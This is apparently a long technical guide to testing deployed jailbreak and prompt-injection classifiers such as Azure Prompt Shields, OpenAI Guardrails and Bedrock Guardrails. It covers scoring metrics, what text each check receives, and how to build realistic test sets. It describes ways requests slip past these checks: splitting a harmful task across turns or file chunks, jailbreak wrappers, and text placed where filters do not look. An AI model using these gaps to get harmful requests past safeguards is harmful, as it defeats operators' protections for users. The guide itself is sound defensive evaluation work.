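# Deployed jailbreak classifiers and how to test them under realistic use

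## What jailbreak classifiers do and how they are scored

A jailbreak is an input built to make a language model produce output that its rules forbid. A jailbreak classifier is software that checks text going into or out of a language model and returns a verdict on whether the text is harmful or looks like a jailbreak attempt. Companies that build products on other firms' models often rent a classifier as a hosted service or download one as a packaged model. Both forms are classifier APIs, which take text from the application and return a verdict or a score.

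Published scores for these products come mostly from tests on single prompts. Real users hold conversations, retry, paste in documents and return the next day. A good score on isolated prompts doesn't show how well the classifier handles this behavior.

### Where the classifier sits

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, sorts them by whether they act before the prompt reaches the model, while the model is computing its answer, or after the answer exists. A third-party service usually has no access to the model's internals, so it acts before or after the model runs. The application sends it the user's message, the model's answer, or both. OpenAI's Guardrails, a software library that wraps calls to a model, has separate stages for checking the input and the output, plus a "pre-flight" stage.

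How much a false alarm affects a user depends on what the application does with the classifier's verdict. In the scenarios that accompany Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a hosted classifier, one application blocks the prompt and asks the user to reword it, so a false alarm leaves the user without an answer. Another hands the conversation to a human agent. An application can also just log the verdict, in which case a false alarm has almost no effect on the user.

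### Three jobs that products merge

"Jailbreak detection" on a product page can refer to three tasks. Detecting harmful content means deciding whether a text asks for or contains something forbidden, even if it does so plainly. Detecting jailbreak form means looking for manipulation: role-play as an unrestricted system, disguised wording, or attempts to cancel the model's instructions. Detecting prompt injection depends on where the text comes from, because it means finding instructions that someone has placed in a web page, email or document the model will read, in order to redirect it against the wishes of its user or operator.

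Vendors classify these inputs differently. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation for one check in the Guardrails library, a plainly worded request for dangerous instructions is not a jailbreak, and developers should leave it to a separate moderation check. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a small downloadable classifier. According to its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, it instead uses a single "malicious" label for both jailbreaks and injections. The label depends only on whether the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, regardless of whether the request is harmful.

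Different types of detector can reach different verdicts on the same harmless request. Suppose a student studying how web addresses handle special characters asks a chatbot to hold the rest of the conversation in URL encoding, the scheme that turns a space into %20. A harmful-content detector would not flag this. A detector of jailbreak form built to Microsoft's definition would, because Microsoft lists almost exactly this request as an example of a prompt attack, since attackers use encodings to get round a system's rules. An injection detector would let the request pass because it came from the student and not a third party, but it might flag the same sentence in a handout the student had uploaded. Under Meta's definition, the verdict probably depends on the application, because the request overrides something only if the developer had already fixed the output format.

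Some injection checks look only at what the model does, not at wording. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to schedule a meeting, and the assistant also calls a function that fetches bank accounts. That call is evidence of injection because it is unrelated to the user's request.

These definitions determine what counts as a mistake. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 classifiers and general models, scores intent, so it counts a harmless request written in the form of a known jailbreak (a wrapped benign request) as harmless. Under Meta's rule, a classifier may be right to flag the same text if the wrapper contains an explicit override. Both rules are defensible, but a detector built to one will score badly under the other. That mismatch probably explains a good part of the median false-positive rate of 50.4% that *BELLS-O* reports for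 dedicated detectors on jailbreak-shaped inputs.

### Guard models and general models used as judges

One of the two kinds of classifier available is the guard model, which its developer has trained specifically to sort text into safe and unsafe. Prompt Guard 2 is a small guard model that comes in two versions. By Meta's measurements on a data-centre GPU, the 86-million-parameter version takes about 92 milliseconds to classify a text, and the 22-million-parameter version takes about 19. Prompt Guard 2 returns a label and a score, without an explanation.

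The alternative is to prompt a general language model to judge whether a text is harmful. OpenAI's jailbreak check works this way, with GPT-4.1 mini as the default judge, and returns a confidence score and a written reason. This approach is slower, with OpenAI's check taking a median of about 1.5 seconds with the default model and 7.4 seconds with GPT-5. NVIDIA's *Using Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for its own guardrails toolkit, warns that a similar self-check can be expensive to run on every prompt. However, general models may be better at judging odd-looking but innocent text. Waibl and colleagues suggest, as a plausible reading of their results, that general models draw on broad text understanding, while many specialised classifiers react to surface features of known attacks.

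The two kinds also return different outputs. *CircleGuardBench*, from White Circle, a company that sells its own guard models, compares the formats. Llama Guard gives probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", the moderation services of OpenAI and Google give a score for each category of harm, and a prompted general model may give only a verdict in words. An evaluator can adjust the cut-off only when the output includes a probability or score.

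Large laboratories also run their own classifiers, which outside testers mostly cannot access. Waibl and colleagues left Anthropic's out of their comparison because the company deploys them around its own models and does not offer them as a separate product. The design would also make it awkward to separate them from the models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins with a linear probe, a very small classifier that works on the guarded model's internal activations while the model writes. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate classifier model. A third party who could send only text would not have the activations the probe needs.

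The evidence for such systems therefore comes from the developer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service. Cunningham and colleagues report that the newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and that human testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it under a protocol that Anthropic set. These figures come from more realistic conditions than most published ones, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests, and a flag rate on unlabelled traffic counts correct flags and false alarms together.

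### Detection rate, false alarms and precision

Suppose an evaluator sends a classifier 1,000 messages, 200 of them attacks that it should flag and 800 harmless. The counts below are invented.

| | Attacks | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Let through | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 180 out of 220, or about 82%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 94%. That figure makes the classifier look better than it is, because one that never flagged anything would still score 80% on the same messages.

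A detection rate means little alone, because a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. It is also an average over whatever attacks the evaluator included. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that work from the guarded model's internal signals. These are not third-party APIs, but their detection rates are averages too. When guarding Meta's Llama-3, one detector, MTK, caught 74% of attacks on average across twelve attack families, but only 0.2% in one of those families, which relies on adversarial suffixes.

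A missed attack does not always do harm, because the model behind the classifier may refuse it. Wang and colleagues therefore use two separate figures. Their "pass guardrail rate" is the share of attacks that the classifier lets through, or 100% minus the detection rate. Their attack success rate counts only the attacks that pass the classifier and also draw a harmful answer. The model might have refused all, some or none of the 20 misses in the table.

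False-positive rates depend heavily on which harmless messages are in the test. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's cut-off to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With the same cut-off, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users, depending on the guarded model.

Precision depends on the base rate, the share of real traffic that the classifier should flag, so it can change even when the classifier stays the same. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a phishing email filter with a detection rate of 99.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.8% had a precision of only 71% when 2% of the mail was phishing. A fifth of the messages in the table are attacks, a much larger share than most applications see, so precision would be lower than 82% with ordinary users.

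### Thresholds, ROC curves and AUC

Most classifiers give each message a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages. OpenAI advises starting its jailbreak check at a threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if the check flags too many edgy but harmless prompts, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts.

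That advice works only if the scores are spread out, and sometimes they are not. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, so moving the threshold had almost no effect, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The finding covers one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks, but it is easy to plot any classifier's scores and check whether any fall between the two ends.

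An ROC curve plots a classifier's detection rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) summarizes the plot in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), a paper on cherry-picked models, explains AUC the same way. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

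AUC is popular because computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but an operator has to choose one and usually wants very few false alarms. False-positive rates below 1% take up one hundredth of the ROC plot's width, so a classifier could detect nothing in that range, detect everything above it, and still have an AUC of 0.99. It would be useless to an operator who can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of messages.

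Two classifiers with similar AUCs can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-positive rate. On Meta's private benchmark of English prompts, the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the second had 0.998. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%.

OpenAI reports an AUC of 0.928 for its default judge, but a detection rate of zero at 1% false positives. The same results table gives a precision of 0.968 at detection rates of both 80% and 90%, on a sample split evenly between attacks and harmless conversations, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 3%. The most likely explanation is that the judge's scores cluster at a few values, so every threshold flags either nothing or at least roughly 3% of harmless conversations. The judge might still suit an operator who can accept 3% false positives,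 but neither the AUC nor the zero detection rate shows this.

A small change in the false-positive rate can come with a large change in detection. Tehabsim and colleagues report one case in which detection of an attack family rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. They recommend reporting detection separately for each attack family at a stated low false-positive rate, measured on traffic like the deployment's own, with AUC as a supplement.

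### A study assistant as the running example

A hypothetical company offers a study assistant to university students. It handles 10,000 conversations a day with ten user messages each, or 100,000 user messages a day. The company rents its language model from one vendor and a classifier API from another. Students paste in lecture notes, upload past exam papers, ask for the same explanation three times and tell the assistant to play a hostile oral examiner. Toxicology and computer security students use vocabulary that looks alarming out of context. A small but unknown number of users want something the company must not provide. This kind of setting is ordinary, and Microsoft lists an e-learning platform among the uses of Prompt Shields, with checks on both student prompts and uploaded documents.

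The company wants to know whether the classifier is worth using, and at what threshold. Before scoring any conversations, an evaluator should know how much of each conversation the classifier receives, because a classifier that receives only the newest message cannot detect an attack that is visible only when five messages are read together.

1. Finding out what the classifier receives: does the application send the newest message alone, or also the earlier conversation, the uploaded documents and the model's answer?
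2. Deciding what to flag and building a test set: which messages does the company want to stop, and do the test messages resemble what students really send?
3. Testing single requests: how many attacks of each family does the classifier catch at a false-positive rate the company can accept?
4. Testing whole conversations: when a harmful request takes shape over several turns, does the flag come before the harmful answer or after it?
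5. Testing split tasks: what does the classifier catch when a user divides a harmful task into separate requests that each look harmless?
6. Measuring false alarms: out of 100,000 messages a day, how many harmless ones does the classifier flag, and which students wrote them?
7. Testing the full application: once the model's own refusals and the company's response to each flag come into play, how much harm still gets through, and what do ordinary students lose?

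## Finding out what the classifier receives

When a student asks the study assistant a question, the language model receives the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages and answers, any uploaded files and the new question. The classifier may receive only the question. Many companies also send their traffic through a gateway, a program that passes requests to several vendors, and a gateway can join messages, omit some or split long ones. An evaluator who doesn't check what the classifier receives can score it on whole conversations that never reach it in the live product.

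### Making the list

The evaluator follows one request from the student's browser to the verdict and writes down what each program passes on.

1. List every program that handles the message before the classifier does: the web client, the company's server, any agent framework or gateway, and the vendor's own service.
2. List everything the model receives, and note for each item whether the classifier receives it too. The usual items are the newest user message, earlier user messages, the model's earlier answers, the system prompt, uploaded or retrieved documents, images, and the calls that the model makes to outside tools together with their results. Then add two items that the model may not receive: the user's other sessions, and the answer the model has just written.
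3. For each item that does arrive, find out which check runs on it and whether that check is on by default. A service may run a harmful-content check on the model's answer and a jailbreak check only on the user's message.
4. Find the maximum length, and what happens to text beyond it. The service may return an error or drop the excess, or a gateway may split the text.
5. Confirm each entry with a test call.

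"Depends on a setting" is a common entry. The evaluator should write down the setting's name and current value, because an engineer may later change it without thinking of the classifier. It also helps to save a dated copy of every vendor page, because most have no date and vendors rewrite them.

### Azure: the newest message and tagged documents

Microsoft offers Prompt Shields in two forms on Azure, its cloud platform, and they take different inputs. A company can call Prompt Shields directly, whatever model it uses, or host its model in Microsoft Foundry, where Prompt Shields is one of several filters around the model.

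According to Microsoft's quickstart, a direct call has two fields: a string for the user's prompt and a list of strings for documents. The service returns a true-or-false verdict on the prompt and on each document. The request has no field for earlier turns, the model's answers, the system prompt or the user's identity, so a student's first message and their fortieth attempt in an evening produce the same request if the wording is the same.

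An application could copy the earlier conversation into the prompt string, but the classifier might flag a pasted transcript for its form alone. Microsoft lists a "conversation mockup", meaning invented turns inside a single user message, among the attacks that Prompt Shields detects. Running some harmless transcripts first would help check for this. The transcript may also be too long. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a page from about 2024, gives a limit of 10,000 characters for the prompt and allows up to five documents with 10,000 characters in total. Ten answers of 1,500 characters each would exceed the prompt limit even without the questions. Microsoft names over-length text as a cause of the service's "bad request" error, so an application that sends too much gets an error and no verdict.

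In Foundry, the company sends the whole conversation to the model, and Microsoft's software selects the part to filter. According to Microsoft's page for the older "classic" portal, the input checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the optional Prompt Shields check, cover only the latest "user" content. The guide to the newer portal gives the rule in almost the same words. At the eighth question of a study session, the model therefore receives all eight questions and the seven earlier answers, while the input filter receives only the eighth question.

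According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the harmful content filters run on both the prompt and the completion (the model's output), but the jailbreak check runs only on user input.

Foundry examines a handout as a document only if the application wraps it in document tags and escapes its special characters so that the safety system can parse it. The developer also has to turn on the check for hidden instructions in documents, which is off by default, while the jailbreak check on user prompts is on, according to Microsoft's list of default settings. If the study assistant does none of this, the jailbreak check should still cover an uploaded handout pasted into the student's newest message, because that is user content, but neither check covers a handout placed in the system prompt.

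One of Microsoft's examples puts the tagged document in the user message, and another puts it in the system message. The guide doesn't specify whether the classifier still checks a document at question eight if it was tagged at question three. This is worth testing because students often upload a file once and then discuss it for an hour.

Agents, which are systems that call outside tools as they work, can be filtered at more points. Microsoft supports four: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. These filters cover only agents built in Foundry's own agent service. The two tool filters are in preview and work only with certain tools, including Azure AI Search, Azure Functions and Bing. They have no effect on other tools, even when the developer has switched them on.

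An agent's settings also replace those of the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, a model has a violence filter on input and output, and the agent using it has its own violence filter at those two points but none for tools. The agent's settings apply, so nothing scans its tool calls for violence. An evaluator who reads only the model's settings would get the list of scanned points wrong.

### OpenAI: ten turns by default

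The jailbreak check in OpenAI's Guardrails library uses up to ten turns of the conversation by default in both the Python and JavaScript versions. In the Python version, developers can set the maximum to one to check single turns.

How much of a conversation a ten-turn window covers depends on what counts as a turn. If a turn is one message, the window covers five questions and their answers, half of a typical study-assistant conversation. If a turn is a question and its answer, the window covers all of it. Either way, the opening message drops out of the window once the conversation is long enough.

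At question eight, then, OpenAI's check could use something the student wrote at question five, but Foundry's input filter could not. A general model used as a judge may still make poor use of the earlier text, and tests on whole conversations would show whether it does.

OpenAI's separate Moderation service takes a much plainer input. OpenAI's *Create moderation* describes the input as a string, a list of strings, or a list of text and image items. A developer can paste a conversation into the string, but the service has no separate field to mark which lines are the student's and which are the assistant's.

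OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the service's categories, which do not include jailbreaks. The service checks both text and images for sexual content, self-harm and violence, except that it checks only text for sexual content involving minors. It also checks only text for harassment, hate and "illicit" content, the category for advice on breaking the law. If a student uploads a photograph of a page, the service receives the photograph but does not check it for illicit advice.

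### Amazon Bedrock: whatever the developer tags

Amazon Web Services (AWS) hosts models from several developers on Bedrock and sells a filter for them called Bedrock Guardrails. Application developers can tag parts of a prompt to control what the filter evaluates. In AWS's example for InvokeModel, one of the commands for calling a model, the filter checks only the tagged user input for prompt attacks. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post, adds that with this command a prompt without tags gets no prompt-attack check. A blog post is weak evidence of how a vendor's product behaves, but the claim is consistent with AWS's example and takes five minutes to test.

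AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* also notes that a developer may want to evaluate only the current input, because earlier messages and answers may already have gone through the filter. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has an option that tags only the latest user message for evaluation, to save time and money in long conversations. It looks for the last user message containing text or an image, because tool results can come after what the user typed. The tool results appear to stay outside the tags.

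AWS's reasoning holds when each message is harmful or harmless by itself. It fails when the harm lies in the combination.

### The products side by side

| Product | Text that the check receives | Limits and defaults | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields, called directly | One user prompt and a list of documents | 10,000 characters for the prompt; five documents with 10,000 characters in total | Quickstart undated (API version 2024-09-01); limits from about 2024 |
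| Azure OpenAI filters in Foundry | Newest user content and tagged documents; for harmful content, also the model's answer | Jailbreak check on; document-attack check off | Undated, for both portals |
| Foundry agents | User input, tool calls, tool responses and final output | Tool checks in preview and only for listed tools | Undated |
| OpenAI Guardrails, jailbreak check | Newest input and recent conversation | Ten turns, adjustable | Undated |
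| OpenAI Moderation | Text or images without speaker labels | No jailbreak category; some categories for text only | Reference undated; developer information June 2, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails with InvokeModel | For prompt attacks, the user input that the developer tags | Without tags, no prompt-attack check, according to Barking Iguana | Undated |

A company that uses a downloadable model such as Llama Prompt Guard 2 runs the model itself and builds the input in its own code, so the evaluator doesn't need a vendor page for most of this. For a hosted product outside the table, such as Google's Model Armor or Lakera Guard, the evaluator can fill in a row from the vendor's reference page and test it the same way.

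### How gateways cut up long text

Ten thousand characters is only a few pages of lecture notes, so several gateways split longer text before sending it to Prompt Shields. TrueFoundry's gateway sends non-overlapping pieces of at most 9,500 characters, which leaves some room because it and Azure count characters differently. It cuts at a paragraph break if possible, then at a line break, the end of a sentence or a gap between words, and it cuts through a word only as a last resort. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes a similar scheme that cuts between words at the 10,000-character limit. Both gateways block the whole request if any piece is flagged.

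AISIX, a gateway from the company API7, also splits text at 10,000 characters and never drops any to make it fit, according to API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. For Azure's harmful-content check, AISIX's settings also determine which messages are included in the text. One setting removes the system prompt and any history that the model has already answered. Another controls whether tool results from the current turn are included with the user's messages. Two companies using the same gateway and Azure service can therefore be running quite different checks.

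LiteLLM claims that its method analyzes long prompts without "losing context". The method keeps all the words, but it loses meaning that spans several pieces of a prompt, because Azure returns a verdict on each piece separately.

Suppose students upload two long files, and the gateway cuts each into two halves. The first file opens with a request to polish the text at the end so that the student can send it to a flatmate, and that text is a birthday greeting. The second opens by asking which chapter of a crime novel the text at the end comes from, and that text is a threatening letter. Both files are harmless. A third file that opens like the first and ends like the second would be a request to polish a threat so that the uploader can send it to a real person.

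If the classifier passes both harmless files, it has passed all four halves. The third file consists of two of those halves, so the classifier passes it too. The classifier can catch the third file only by flagging at least one of the harmless files, and more training can't change that as long as it receives the halves separately.

Overlapping pieces would help when a cut lands in the middle of a sentence, but not in this example, where the related passages are pages apart. Splitting can also cause false alarms, because the classifier receives the threatening letter without the question about the novel, and because every extra piece is another chance to flag something harmless.

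An evaluator can measure how splitting long files affects the classifier's verdicts by taking a few test files whose important passages fall in different pieces and shortening the filler until each file fits into one call. If the verdicts change, the splitting is the likely cause, although the filler can also affect a score.

### A ceiling on detection

The crime-novel example is one case of a more general limit, which two other conversations also show. A student has pasted in notes on blinded drug trials, where patients don't learn whether their tablet contains the drug, and is asking about a patient in the notes. Another user has spent several messages on getting a flatmate to swallow a sleeping tablet. Both then ask, "Would it still work if she didn't know she'd taken it?"

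A classifier that receives only the newest message sees identical text in both cases, so however good it is, it can't flag the second user without also flagging the student.

The same reasoning gives a bound for a whole set of conversations. P(x) is the share of harmful cases in which the classifier receives the text x, and Q(x) is the corresponding share of harmless cases. If the classifier flags a set of texts A, its detection rate is the sum of P(x) over A, and its false-positive rate is the sum of Q(x) over A. The difference between the two rates is therefore the sum of P(x) − Q(x) over A.

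That sum is as large as possible when A contains every text with P(x) greater than Q(x) and no text with P(x) smaller than Q(x). Its value is then the total variation distance between P and Q, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The distance is 0 when harmful and harmless cases produce the same texts equally often, and 1 when they have no text in common. So for any classifier:

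detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance between P and Q

A classifier with some randomness in its verdicts can't beat the bound, because its rates are averages over fixed rules that each obey it.

Removing a field, such as the earlier conversation, can't raise the distance. A classifier that receives every field can still apply any rule that uses only the newest message, so the best rule with more text is at least as good as the best rule with less. If the removed field adds no useful information, the best rule without it does equally well.

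To illustrate the bound with invented numbers, we can sort 100 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones by what the newest message shows.

| Newest message | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose plain from the message alone | 60 | 0 |
| The question about the tablet | 40 | 5 |
| Plainly harmless | 0 | 95 |

The distance is (0.60 − 0) + (0.40 − 0.05), or 0.95. A classifier that flags the first two rows reaches that ceiling, with a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

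If an operator can accept false alarms on only 1% of harmless conversations, detection falls to 60%, although the general bound allows 96%. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score has to flag all the tablet questions or none of them. Flagging them all would exceed the 1% limit, so it flags none. At low false-positive rates, then, the bound can be far above what any classifier could achieve, and even a few ambiguous messages among the harmless conversations greatly reduce detection.

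An evaluator can't measure this distance from chat logs alone, because nearly every message of any length is unique. A sample of real traffic would show almost no overlap between harmful and harmless texts, which would suggest a distance close to 1. A more practical method is to write pairs of conversations like the two about the tablet, with the same newest message after a harmful and a harmless history. For a classifier that receives only that message, the distance on such a set is zero, so the two rates must be equal, apart from chance variation if the verdicts are partly random. If the detection rate is clearly higher, the classifier must be receiving something else, and the evaluator's list contains a mistake.

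### What the ceiling leaves open

Unlike the question about the tablet, most messages can be judged without the earlier conversation. A student's request for a summary of chapter four is harmless whatever came before it, and many attackers state what they want in full. The ceiling may therefore be close to 1 for much of an application's traffic.

A classifier without any history still checked each earlier message from the user with the flatmate as it arrived. If one of them gave the plan away, the classifier had a chance to flag it then. AWS's case for leaving history out is sound on this point. The missing history matters most when no single message was enough to reveal the plan, or when the application logged the earlier flag and let the conversation continue.

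An output check may also catch what the input check misses. The model works from the whole conversation, so its answer to the student would probably discuss drug trials, while its answer to the other user might discuss sleeping tablets and the flatmate. An output check can use that difference, so the application as a whole can perform better than the input check alone would allow. It doesn't help if the answer is as ambiguous as the question, for instance if the model replies "Yes, it would."

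The bound applies to the information the classifier has when it returns its verdict. A stateful classifier keeps information from earlier requests and can use it even if the current request contains only one message, so the evaluator should count the stored information as part of the input.

### Checking the list with marker text

Documentation can be out of date, and a company's engineers may misremember what their code does. The simplest check is to plant harmless nonsense words in a test conversation and see which ones reach the classifier.

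The tester puts a different marker word in each item on the list, including the system prompt, each student message, and each tool result. To get a marker into the assistant's answers, the tester can ask the assistant to repeat a word. A long upload needs several markers, placed at the start, just before and just after the length limit, and at the end. The tester should invent the conversation and send it from a test account, so that no real student's text ends up in the log.

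The company then records every request at the last program it controls before the classifier and searches those records for the marker words. If a word appears, the item containing it was sent. If a word is missing, one of the company's programs left it out, and the records of the earlier programs show which one. If the company puts numbered markers in fifteen questions and fifteen answers, the lowest number sent shows how far back the window goes and whether a "turn" means a single message or a question with its answer.

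Some products make this easier. According to OpenAI's documentation, the JavaScript version of its jailbreak check returns the text it analyzed, so the tester can search that text directly. The Python version returns the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in its prompt. LiteLLM counts the characters it sends to Prompt Shields. With either count, the tester can add 3,000 characters of harmless filler to an old message and repeat the call. If the count hardly changes, the classifier isn't receiving the old message.

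Markers don't work in Foundry, because the filter runs inside Microsoft's service. The company's log will show the whole conversation being sent to Microsoft, since the model needs it, but not which part Microsoft passes to the filter. The tester instead needs a harmless sentence that the filter reliably flags. Microsoft's URL-encoding example is a good candidate.

The tester sets the filter to report without blocking and sends that sentence as the newest message. If the filter flags it, the tester moves the sentence to an earlier student message, makes the newest message something bland, and tries again. The tester then puts the sentence in the system prompt, and so on through the list. The same method works for Bedrock, with and without tags.

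A flag in one of these positions is good evidence that the filter receives that text, as long as the same conversation isn't flagged without the sentence. The lack of a flag is weaker evidence that the filter doesn't receive it, because a classifier might receive an old message and give it little weight. Trying several different sentences a few times each makes the result more reliable. The tester should also look for error messages, since a request can go through without a verdict when the filter is down.

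For the study assistant, suppose the company's server calls Prompt Shields without a gateway and sends it the newest message and the text of any new upload. The completed list might look like this.

| Item | Does the classifier receive it? | How the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| Newest student message | Yes | Marker in the logged call |
| Earlier student messages | No | Markers missing |
| The assistant's answers | No | Markers missing |
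| System prompt | No | Marker missing |
| New upload of up to 10,000 characters | Yes, as a document | Marker in the documents field |
| Longer upload | No | The service returns an error and no verdict |
| Upload from an earlier question | No | Marker missing |
| Results from the library search tool | No | Marker missing |
| Yesterday's session | No | Marker missing; the request has no field for it |

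The company can close the gap left by the longer upload before any scoring begins, by splitting the file or refusing it. The other missing items determine how to run the tests. If the evaluator pastes the whole conversation into the prompt field, the score will apply to a setup that no student uses. The test program should build its requests with the same code as the live server, and the evaluator should resend the markers whenever someone changes the gateway, the framework or the classifier's settings.

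## Deciding what to flag and building a realistic test set

A student finds a prompt on a forum that tells a chatbot to drop its rules and play a rude, unrestricted character. She pastes it into the study assistant and asks for an explanation of the Krebs cycle, hoping the character will make revision less dull. If the classifier flags her message, the evaluator could record either a correct detection or a false alarm. Which one is right depends on what the company wants to stop, so the company has to decide that before anyone writes a test message.

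### Harmful intent or jailbreak form

Under an intent policy, the classifier should flag messages that ask for something the company must not provide, whatever their wording. Under a form policy, it should flag messages that use a known manipulation technique, whatever they ask for. The Krebs cycle message is a false alarm under the intent policy and a correct detection under the form policy.

The invented counts below show how much the choice can change a score.

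| Message | Number sent | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in plain words | 100 | 40 |
| Harmful request in a jailbreak wrapper | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless request in plain words | 700 | 7 |

Under the intent policy, the classifier should flag the 200 harmful requests. It flags 135 of them (a detection rate of 67.5%) and wrongly flags 97 of the 800 harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 12.1%). Under the form policy, it should flag the 200 wrapped messages. It flags 185 of them (92.5%) and wrongly flags 47 of the other 800 (5.9%). The form policy makes the classifier look much better, although its verdicts are the same under both policies and 40 of those 47 false positives are harmful requests that the company would want to catch.

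The best argument for flagging form is that a jailbreak prompt can set rules for the rest of the conversation and leave the harmful request for a later message. A classifier that receives only the newest message then gets the two separately, and the request may look mild by itself. Form is also easier to label, because a labeller can recognize a role-play template without guessing what the user wants. And some companies don't want users to override their instructions, even for harmless reasons.

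The argument for flagging intent is that the student with the Krebs cycle question did nothing the company needs to prevent, and blocking her turns away a legitimate user. Form detectors also miss many harmful requests made in plain words. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested two of Meta's guard models on the same attacks. Prompt Guard 2, which detects form, flagged 36.7% of plainly harmful requests, while Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, flagged 97.4%. On jailbreaks, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 48.5% and Llama Guard 28.9%. A company that buys only a form detector still needs something to catch people who ask directly.

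Benchmark designers haven't agreed on a policy either. Waibl and colleagues score intent, so they count flags on wrapped benign requests as false positives. The median false-positive rate on these requests in their test was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for dedicated detectors. In an earlier benchmark from the same research centre, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) report how often each system flags such requests but leave the figure out of the overall score because they see no consensus on the right verdict.

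An evaluator can postpone the choice by giving every test message two labels, one for whether the request is harmful and one for whether it uses a jailbreak technique. The same verdicts can then be scored under either policy. The company still has to choose eventually, and its response to a flag is a good guide. If a flag blocks the student, intent is the fairer standard. If a flag only adds a line to a log that someone reviews, flagging form does little harm and may give early warning. The study assistant could reasonably block on intent and log on form, with a separate threshold for each.

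### What real users send

Three public collections give some idea of how people write to chatbots. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations from people who were offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) labels opening messages to Vicuna, an open chatbot, for toxicity and jailbreaking. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects prompts that people share online, a set that other researchers call In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts.

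| Collection | How the researchers gathered it | Size and dates | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, open to anyone who agreed to publication | 1,039,785 conversations, April 2023 to May 2024 | People who would not agree to publication, and most people outside technical and Reddit circles |
| ToxicChat | A random sample of first messages to Vicuna's online demo | 10,166 messages, March 30 to April 12, 2023 | Follow-up messages, nearly all languages but English, and users of the large commercial chatbots |
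| In-the-Wild Jailbreak Prompts | Posts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, plus two open datasets | 15,140 prompts, 1,405 of them jailbreaks, December 2022 to December 2023 | People who keep their prompts private, and whatever users typed after pasting a prompt |

The labels in these sets follow different policies. Lin and colleagues use "jailbreaking" for messages that try to trick the chatbot into toxic output, so the label requires both the form and the intent. They label 1.75% of their messages (about 180) as jailbreaking and 7.10% as toxic. The Krebs cycle message would probably get neither label.

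Shen and colleagues label prompts as jailbreaks by their form. They relied mostly on the tags that users had given their own posts, then had three people check 400 prompts, and the three agreed almost perfectly. But a shared template may contain no harmful request until someone adds one, and when they tested models, Shen and colleagues added their own forbidden questions. So an evaluator whose policy is to flag prompts by intent can't use their jailbreak label as it stands.

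None of the collections resembles a study assistant's traffic. In a sample of English conversations from WildChat, 61.9% were categorized as "assisting or creative writing" and 6.1% as mathematical reasoning. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, describes a cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of a million conversations. Zhao and colleagues suspect that their anonymous service attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site with accounts. Of the user messages that OpenAI's Moderation service flagged as toxic, 88.5% were sexual. A company should therefore match the proportions of its test set to its own traffic and use the public collections to find habits that a test writer might not think of.

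One such habit is pasting in long text. The average user message in WildChat has 296 tokens, about four times the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the standard deviation is above 1,600, so a small share of messages must be very long. A test set of one-sentence requests would never trigger the length limits and text splitting that affect a classifier's input.

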